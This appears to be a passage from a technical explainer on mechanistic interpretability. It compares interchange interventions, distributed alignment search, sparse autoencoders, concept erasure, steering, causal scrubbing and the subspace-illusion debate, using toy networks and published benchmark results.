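Another way to divide up an activation is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstruct the vector from that list. Training it requires no hypothesis about what the features mean. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the autoencoder is only an approximate translation in the terms of *Causal Abstraction*.

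The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these units on the same tasks. One task uses multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has choices A to D with the fourth correct, and the source question has choices M to P with the second correct. Replacing the base question's position variable with the source's should make the model answer B, while replacing the letter variable should make it answer N. The test therefore shows whether a method has separated the two variables.

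The table gives scores for the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model. Each entry is the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. For neurons (here, any single entries of the vector), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and autoencoder features, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the ones that best matched the variable.

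| What the swap replaces | Answer position | Answer letter | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
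| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average for all four variables. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only method that builds its features with the algorithm as a guide, whereas the masks can only select from existing features. They treat its performance as a target for the other methods. More strikingly, autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. This counts against using them to find a variable someone has already named, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they help researchers discover variables nobody had thought of.

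In the continent task, about half the prompts ask about something else, such as the city's language, and for these the swap should not change the answer. Leaving the network alone would therefore score around 50. Compared with that baseline, swapping the whole vector achieved almost nothing, and DAS got about halfway from the baseline to a perfect score. *PLOT* (2026) objects to such mixed tests and scores the two kinds of pairs separately, because a method that has found nothing can still do perfectly on the pairs that require no change.

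In the addition task, the variable is the 1 that people carry from the units to the tens. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, a successful swap changes the answer from 42 to 32. The results for Llama-3.1 were weak, and those for the smaller Gemma-2 were at chance. These results don't show whether the models carry no 1 at all or store it in a form that no linear direction captures.

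The benchmark also covers the heads in GPT-2 small that pass on the position and identity of a repeated name. Mueller and colleagues used a simple formula to predict the model's preference between the two names, then measured the squared error of the prediction after each swap. Assigning the two signals to whole heads gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Assigning them to directions within the heads lowered the errors to 2.20 and 2.08.

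A second part of the benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits. Circuits found with interchange values scored better than those found with means or optimal constants, which is expected because the test also used interchange values. Patching every connection exactly did very well on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5, gradient-based estimates found circuits much closer to the full model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method may have done worse because it used fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

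Later entries improved on DAS, though not on every task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two variants from one team that add nonlinear functions during training. On the continent task with Llama-3.1, the variants averaged 84 and 83, compared with 75 for DAS. The variant tried on addition averaged 53, no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find a variable that the model doesn't contain, and they ask for more controls. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds one control by also swapping randomly chosen directions, with the same number of dimensions and at the same places in the network. Most of its scores, like the benchmark's, come from single runs. At the one place where it repeated the experiment three times, the spread was 0.9 points either way, so small gaps between methods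 mean little.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to remove information about a concept, such as grammatical gender, from an activation. In its simplest form, it projects out one direction:

new h = h − (a · h) a

This sets the coordinate along a to zero and leaves the perpendicular coordinates unchanged. It is a hard intervention on a redefined variable, and repeating it has no further effect.

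The direction often comes from a linear probe, a simple model that learns to predict the concept from the activation. A probe learns from observed activations, whereas DAS learns from the results of interventions. As Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*, a probe can predict a concept accurately even if the network never uses that information.

Zero is no more neutral for a direction than for a neuron. Projecting out p is the same as the earlier do(p = 0), and the resulting output of 1 for (3, 1) is also the network's output on (0, 1). The projection therefore has the same effect as changing x₁ to 0, which is different from withholding information about x₁. Setting p instead to 5.25, its mean over the four inputs, gives an output of about 6.1.

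Erasing two concepts can break the first law if their directions aren't perpendicular. For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (4, 2). Setting h₁ to zero and then projecting out p gives (−1, 1) and an output of −1. The reverse order gives (0, −1) and an output of 0. Each operation obeys the second law, but the two together don't form an intervention algebra. A researcher who erases several concepts in turn should check whether the order affects the result.

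Geiger and colleagues describe a successful erasure using a causal model with only three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the concept has been erased. When the switch is on, the model loses the abilities that depend on the concept and keeps the rest. The model has no variable for the concept's value, so the experiment can show that the network uses the concept but not how the network uses it.

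### Steering adds a vector

Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation, usually in the residual stream, to push a language model's text in some direction without retraining it:

new h = h + cv

Here v is the steering vector and c is its strength. The new activation depends on the old one, so steering is an interventional. It breaks the second law because shifts add up, so applying it twice at strength 1 is the same as applying it once at strength 2.

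In the example network, adding 1 to both h₁ and h₂ raises p by 2 and leaves q unchanged, which amounts to raising x₁ by 1. The table compares this with setting x₁ to 4 through p, for the three inputs where x₁ ≥ x₂.

| Input | Original output | x₁ set to 4 | Steered once | Steered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| (4, 1) | 13 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

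Setting x₁ to 4 and steering once give the same output on (3, 1) but different outputs on the other two inputs, so testing (3, 1) alone wouldn't distinguish them. Setting gives every input the same x₁, whereas steering shifts each input by the same amount from its starting point. Steering therefore measures the effect of adding more of a concept, not the effect of the concept being present. The strength c doesn't correspond to a fixed value of the concept, and the average effect depends on the sampled inputs as well as on c.

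Steering also combines differently with other interventions. The output for (3, 1) is 18 if we set x₁ to 4 and then steer once, but 13 if we steer first. Two shifts give the same result in either order, and their effects add. An engineer who adds a second steering vector to a model that already has one therefore gets the sum of both, and has to subtract the first to remove it.

We can restore the second law by adding a variable c to the causal model that is normally zero and multiplies the steering vector. Setting c to 1 and then to 2 leaves it at 2, so this is a hard intervention. But c is a variable the researcher added, not the concept itself. The experiment establishes how c affects the output, but not whether changing c changes a variable that the network itself uses. Swaps between real inputs are better suited to testing that.

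The distinction matters because steering can work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose the example network had another neuron, d, that was 0 on every input but added 10d to the output. Adding 1 to d would raise every output by 10, so d would seem an excellent way to control the network. Replacing d with its value on another input would never change anything, because that value is always 0. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but successful control doesn't show how the network computes its output.

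A benchmark of steering therefore measures something different from a benchmark of variables, even when both test the same features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes AxBench as a test of how well methods steer models towards given concepts. Sparse autoencoders did poorly there against simple baselines, as they did in the comparison with neurons. The same review recommends measuring an intervention's effects on behaviours it isn't meant to change. This check would detect a vector that produces the desired text only by disrupting the model's other behaviours, but the idle neuron d could still pass if its effect were narrow.

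## Matching interventions on a network to interventions on an algorithm

Distributed alignment search compares a network's answers after a swap with the answers of a simple algorithm. The theory behind this comparison is causal abstraction, which treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. We can intervene on the network and translate the outcome into the algorithm's variables, or we can translate the intervention first and perform it on the algorithm. The algorithm explains the network if both routes give the same result:

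τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

- N is the network, A is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Nᵢ is the network with that intervention in place.
- Run gives the values of all of a model's variables at the end of the calculation.
- τ translates a complete set of activations into values of the algorithm's variables.
- ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

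The equation must hold for every intervention that ω can translate. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build both maps by assigning each variable X of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a function π_X, which converts the group's activations into a value of X. They ignore any leftover neurons. The map τ applies these functions to all the groups, while ω applies them only to the groups that the intervention sets. ω cannot translate an intervention that sets only part of a group.

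The resulting algorithm is simpler than the network because it drops some neurons, combines others into one variable and treats different activations as the same value. Losing detail can improve an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If we say it pecked at a target because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest it would have ignored a scarlet one.

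### Adding three numbers

The Stanford AI Lab post applies the idea to a network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S₁ = x₁ + x₂, keeps the third number in a separate variable w, and then outputs S₁ + w. To test whether the hidden neuron L₃ plays the role of S₁, we take [1, 3, 5] as the base input and [4, 5, 6] as the source input:

1. On the base input, S₁ is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input, S₁ is 9 and the output is 15.
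2. In the algorithm, we run the base input with S₁ set to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
3. In the network, we run the base input with L₃ set to its activation on the source input, and compare the output with 14.

The table lists what several possible outputs would suggest about L₃.

| Output after swapping L₃ | What L₃ brought from the source input |
|---|---|
| 14 | The first two numbers (4 + 5 + 5) |
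| 9 | Nothing that affects the output |
| 10 | The third number only (1 + 3 + 6) |
| 12 | The first number only (4 + 3 + 5), or the second and third (1 + 5 + 6) |
| 15 | All three numbers |

An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. An output of 9 refutes it, because S₁ differs between the two inputs and swapping it should have changed the result. The two readings of 12 show that a single pair can't settle what a neuron contains, so the test needs many pairs.

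Suppose L₃ stores twice the sum, and the network halves it before adding the third number. The function π for S₁ then divides by 2. Setting L₃ to 18 translates into do(S₁ = 9), and both routes end with S₁ = 9, w = 5 and an output of 14. If L₃ were instead two neurons that stored x₁ and x₂ separately, π would add them, and the algorithm would still pass. Causal abstraction therefore allows the network to store more information than the algorithm does.

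### Right answers and wrong swaps

Few networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base input b and source input s for which the swap gives the same output in both models:

N(b; do(L ← L(s))) = A(b; do(S ← S(s)))

Here L is the group of neurons that we assign to the algorithm's variable S, and L(s) and S(s) are their values on the source input. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

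A network can be right on every input and still score very low. Suppose an addition network has a neuron that computes x₂ + x₃, and we wrongly match it to S₁. Swapping the neuron's value in the example gives 1 + 11 = 12 instead of 14. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the network's and algorithm's outputs after the swap agree for only 6.7% of input pairs.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the network and algorithm look much more alike. The algorithm copies each of two binary inputs into its own variable and answers "true" if both are 1. The network has two neurons, g₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and g₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network is right on all four inputs. The table shows the four swaps of g₁ for which the algorithm answers "true".

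| Source input (for g₁) | Base input (for g₂) | g₁ + g₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | true |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | false |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | false |

The network fails three of these swaps because each neuron's value also depends slightly on the other input, and the network needs that contribution to pass the threshold. Swapping g₂ produces three more failures, so the network matches the algorithm on 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%. This score overstates the match, since a network that always output "false" would get 75%. Geiger and colleagues corrected all six failures with one step of interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights so that its output after a swap matches the algorithm's.

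A single percentage also doesn't show where the failures are. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore searches for sets of inputs within which every swap works. One can also measure the size of the errors. *Causal Abstraction* considers an algorithm that rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. Its result is 10 less than the true sum rounded down whenever the units digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45% of pairs, so the average error is 4.5.

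The method's early use on language models was more ambitious. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained two models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", as in "every baker eats no bread". The algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. A model based on BERT was right on 88.5% of test examples, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 46.3%. Swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed the algorithm, but gave no sign that the LSTM did. This is consistent with BERT succeeding by following the algorithm, though a comparison with a model that could barely do the task doesn't show whether BERT's success depended on it.

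### Older tests as very small algorithms

We can describe many earlier methods as tests of algorithms with only two or three variables. For example, perturbing an input tests an algorithm that has an input and an output but no intermediate variables. Near the input (3, 1), the example network from earlier sections matches the algorithm y = 5x₁ − 3x₂ − 4, but not for large changes to x₁. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction of the network only for a limited set of interventions.

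Mediation analysis adds a third variable, in the chain input → mediator → output. If the input affects the output only through the mediator, then swapping in the mediator's value from a source run should give the source's output. In the example network, swapping h₂ from the run on (4, 1) into the run on (3, 1) gives 12, while the source's output is 13. The difference of 1 is the direct effect of the input, which doesn't pass through h₂. If the mediator includes both h₁ and h₂, the swap gives 13, because the output depends on nothing else.

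For ablation, the third variable is a switch, as it was for concept erasure, and the algorithm specifies what the network should do in each position of the switch. We might propose that when h₂ is set to zero, the example network just adds its inputs. Setting h₂ to zero on the four inputs gives 4, 5, 4 and 3, which are the sums, so this small algorithm passes. It doesn't describe how h₂ contributes when the switch is off.

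### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation published in 2022, tests an algorithm by making every replacement that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. For the addition hypothesis, with L₃ for S₁, L₁ for w and L₂ irrelevant, it works as follows:

1. Draw a reference input, such as [1, 3, 5]. Here S₁ is 4 and w is 5.
2. For L₃, draw another input with the same S₁, such as [2, 2, 8]. For L₁, draw one with the same w, such as [7, 0, 5].
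3. For L₂, draw any input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into each important neuron. L₃ should depend only on the first two numbers, so its x₁ can come from [2, 9, 1], its x₂ from [6, 2, 0] and its x₃ from any input.
5. Compute the output from all these pieces. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

If the hypothesis is right, the output for the reference input is still 9. An ordinary interchange test would instead change S₁ and check for the new answer, 14.

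Because of this difference, causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that interchange tests reject. Suppose the hypothesis is that L₁ and L₃ each hold all three numbers, and that the output takes x₁ from L₃ and the rest from L₁. Under this hypothesis, only inputs that agree on all three numbers are interchangeable, so scrubbing leaves both neurons unchanged and the hypothesis passes. An interchange test rejects it, because swapping L₃ should give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 but gives 14. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests only which inputs are equivalent for a neuron, and that this is too weak to rule out every wrong hypothesis.

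In other cases causal scrubbing is the stricter test. If one activation feeds two later components, scrubbing can give each component a value from a different input, as path patching does, whereas an ordinary swap gives both the same value. However, scrubbing compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, while interchange intervention accuracy checks every pair of inputs.

Both tests check only the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* makes this point about interchange intervention accuracy, which depends on the algorithm's inner variables only through the answer they produce. Suppose the addition hypothesis includes an extra variable, x₁ − x₂, which the algorithm computes in L₂ and never uses. If L₂ is always zero, both tests still accept the hypothesis. The full equation rejects it because it compares every variable, and no function π can recover x₁ − x₂ from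 a constant.

### When setting a variable has several meanings

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol to show that an intervention on a summary variable can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose, for illustration, that we measure risk as LDL minus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 60 then has a risk of 60. For this patient, do(total = 200) could mean raising LDL to 140, which increases the risk to 80, or raising HDL to 80, which reduces it to 40.

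The equation for causal abstraction rules out a model that contains only total cholesterol and risk. Both interventions on the patient translate into do(total = 200), so the model would have to give a risk of both 80 and 40. One remedy is to keep LDL and HDL as separate variables. Another is to restrict the permitted interventions, for example to a drug that changes LDL but not HDL. With this restriction, a total of 200 always means an LDL of 140 for this patient, but the model no longer covers other treatments.

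The same ambiguity arises inside networks. The example network's output is h₁ + 4 × ReLU(h₂ − 1). For the input (3, 1), setting the sum p = h₁ + h₂ to 4 gave an output of 3 when we held q = h₁ − h₂ fixed, 4 when we held h₁ fixed, and 6 when we held h₂ fixed. Because the output depends on what is held fixed, p alone is not a valid variable for an algorithm, although p and q together are.

*Causal Abstraction* itself contains an example of this problem. A network computes the larger of two positive numbers as (|x₁ − x₂| + x₁ + x₂)/2. Geiger and colleagues compress the neurons that hold the difference into a yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The compressed model outputs x₁ for "yes" and x₂ for "no", which is right for every input. Suppose the base input is (3, 1) and the source is (9, 2). Both are "yes", so the swap should leave the output at 3. In the network, however,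 the swap replaces a difference of 2 with a difference of 7, and the output becomes (7 + 3 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Geiger and colleagues present the compressed model as an abstraction of the network, but it doesn't satisfy their equation, because "yes" covers many activations that have different effects.

### A map that can match anything

So far, the functions that translate activations into variables have been simple, such as halving or adding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction causal abstraction is nearly empty. If we may first apply any invertible function to each layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

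- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof covers interventions that take their values from other runs, as interchange interventions do. The second assumption is that each layer retains all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated function can calculate any variable of any algorithm from a layer's activations. The function stores that variable in one new coordinate and the remaining information in the others. When an intervention changes that coordinate, the inverse function converts the result into activations from which the network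 produces the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The function and its inverse do the algorithm's computation, so a perfect match is not evidence of how the network works.

Even in the example network, the pair (h₁, h₂) is different on each of the four inputs, so a lookup table could map this pair to whether x₁ is even, or to any other fact about the input. Setting h₁ to y and h₂ to 0 makes the network output y, for any non-negative y. A table could therefore supply whatever output the algorithm required after a swap.

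Most of the theorem's assumptions are reasonable for real networks. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail, because some language models may be unable to give certain tokens the highest score. But they prove only that a suitable function exists, and it might be impossible to learn in practice.

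Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiment in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. When they used rotations as the translation, the match with the two-step algorithm became much worse in the third layer. When they used a more flexible network, non-linear but still invertible, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible translations also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. One hypothesis, that the network copies the first object, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of translation, which they attribute to the translations still being too small.

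They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but flexible translations matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size almost perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer translation matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

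The match failed in one test, where accuracy was low on sentences with names that weren't in the data used to fit the translation. The translation had apparently learned to handle particular names, not a variable that the model uses for names in general.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, and most researchers already use linear ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, looks for the algorithm's variables only in linear subspaces. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* also uses a linear translation and cites the theorem as a reason.

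Sutter and colleagues give this only qualified support. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear translations rose as the model learned the task, which suggests the translations were detecting something real. But the researchers could not turn this intuition into a formal argument, and a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. They advise using linear translations when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise the researcher has to trade accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem and never settled it.

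Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. They think it is reasonable to say that the network implements the algorithm, because even a complicated translation shows how to control the network exactly as the algorithm describes. But they allow that such a translation may lack explanatory value.

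They illustrate this with a circuit for the same task of comparing two pairs. One part computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Those two values determine whether the second pair matches, so a translation can turn the circuit into one that compares each pair and then compares the results. No part of the original circuit compares the second pair on its own, and many people would deny that the circuit follows the step-by-step algorithm.

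Geiger and colleagues argue that the difference lies in prediction. Someone who uses the step-by-step algorithm to compare shapes and faces should also be able to compare arrows, once they can tell up from down. We usually want to use an explanation to predict how a network will behave on untested inputs or after further training, and a translation built around the known inputs doesn't help with that. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. They also knew of no pretrained large language model that had been found to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences that way.

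This is a good reason to judge a translation by its results on new kinds of input, such as the unfamiliar names in the Pythia experiment, but a weaker reason to insist on linearity. Allowing only linear translations would miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly, and even a linear translation can overfit its training examples.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a match with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, since several algorithms can match the same network. They instead test whether two networks share an algorithm, which requires no hypothesis about what the algorithm is. Their method alters parts of each network that don't affect the task, then checks whether the altered versions resemble their own original more than they resemble the other network. A score of 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable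 by this comparison. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method still relies on a restriction to linear maps, because it measures resemblance by how well a linear function converts one network's activations into the other's.

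## Interventions that create states the network never reaches

Steering can change a network's output through a neuron that is zero on every ordinary input. That possibility leads to a general objection to explaining networks by intervention:

1. An explanation should describe how the network works on ordinary inputs.
2. An intervention can produce activations that no ordinary input produces.
3. The network's response to those activations can come from parts that are idle on ordinary inputs.
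4. An intervention can therefore have the predicted effect without showing how the network works on ordinary inputs.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Its importance depends on how often the second and third premises hold, and on whether the first applies to the researcher's claim.

### Which states are out of reach

In the example network, the base input (3, 1) gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 2 and an output of 8. Setting h₂ to 0 gives the hidden activations (4, 0). The input (2, 2) produces the same activations, so the rest of the network runs as it does on that input. Adding 2 to h₂ instead gives (4, 4) and an output of 16. On the four inputs in the data, h₂ never exceeds 3 and the output never exceeds 13. The input (4, 0) would produce (4, 4), so whether this state counts as reachable depends on which inputs we allow. Projecting out the direction p gave h₂ a value of −1, which no input can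 produce.

An intervention can create a new combination of neuron values even if each value occurs in the network's ordinary activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that swapping neuron values between ordinary activations always produces another ordinary activation only if every value of one neuron can occur with every value of the others.

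Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three methods cause in Llama models. The methods were DAS, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. They mainly used the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of points must travel to coincide with another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the ordinary ones than two sets of ordinary activations were from each other. The second premise is therefore often true in practice, though they stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

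### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unusual activation does no harm if whatever is unusual about it has no effect on the later layers. For example, raising h₂ to 0.5 on the input (2, 2) creates a combination that is not in the data but leaves the output unchanged. An unusual activation can also change the output without involving idle parts of the network. Adding 2 to h₂ on (3, 1) raises the output through k, which is also active in the ordinary run.

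Grant and colleagues construct a harmful case with a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU neurons is positive. Four activations, a, b, c and d, feed these neurons, and the third computes ReLU(a + b − c − d). The ordinary activation vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third neuron is zero for all four vectors.

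The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A". But only the third neuron is positive, and it is inactive on every real member of class A. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also produces "A", but through a neuron that is active on real members of class A. A success rate would count both cases equally.

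Such a change can also have effects that the experiment misses. Grant and colleagues add a context value that favours a third class, C. In ordinary runs, the network outputs "C" only if this value exceeds 1.25. After the intervention on the first class B activation, a value above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

To reduce this divergence, they add a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, they average the activations from ordinary inputs that have the variable values the swap should produce, then penalise the swapped activation's distance from this average. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy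 stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes absent from training.

The penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a remaining hidden pathway. The target can also be unnatural when it is an average of ordinary activations, because if those activations form a ring, their average lies in the empty middle.

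### The subspace illusion

A search for a direction can find a hidden pathway by accident. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how, using a network that copies its input x to its output y. Its three hidden neurons are a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and its output is y = 2b + c. Neuron c carries the signal. Neuron a is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron b is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but changing it would change the output.

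The table shows what happens when we patch from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1.

| Taken from the source | a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction (a + b)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching a or b alone doesn't change the output, but patching the direction that combines them works as well as patching c. The two inputs differ by 4 in a, and therefore by 4/√2 along the combined direction. Moving the base activation that far along the direction raises a and b by 2 each. Neuron a provides the difference between the inputs, and the resulting increase in b changes the output. DAS is trained only to produce the right output, so its training doesn't favor c over the combined direction.

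Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but isn't part of the known circuit.

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected, meaning that they don't affect its output. To detect the illusion, the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again. For the residual stream, they counted as disconnected the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. A reduction above 100% in the logit difference means that, on average, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than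 the correct one.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

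The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and patching the whole MLP had no such effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random matrices contain no learned mechanism, so this is strong evidence that a patch can succeed without one.

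"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" argues that the illusion is likely wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its hidden activations vary with the signal even if the MLP doesn't use it. Its hidden layer is also wide enough that some direction in it can write almost any signal back to the stream. Patching along the sum of these two directions can therefore change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

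This could also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could edit facts at layers where tracing did not locate them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction in an MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that never stored the fact.

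### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reveal how networks spread information over neurons, and argue that the test for the illusion also rejects good directions.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to c in the copying network. The part of c's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with only this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. The illusory direction keeps two-fifths of its effect, so it wrongly scores higher on the test. Makelov and colleagues rescale the part that affects the output to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues say that this makes the problem worse, but in this network both directions then keep their full effect. Neither version of the test can identify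 the faithful direction here, because the network has only one output. The test is more informative for GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are arbitrary in the copying network, since rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, a similar change would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which is a separate component.

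Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They reproduced an accuracy of about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, and interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This warning is fair, but GPT-2's average logit difference is about 3.5, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial effect for one component.

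Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could match an algorithm that just returns the source's answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names and templates.

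Wu and colleagues also claim that interchange interventions, by construction, produce only activations that inputs can produce. The copying network is a counterexample. Its inputs produce only activations of the form (x, 0, x), but patching c or the combined direction produces activations outside this set. Patching c is harmless because the resulting state, (1, 0, 5), differs from the ordinary state (5, 0, 5) only in a neuron that the output ignores, but patching the combined direction is misleading because it affects the output through b, which no input activates.

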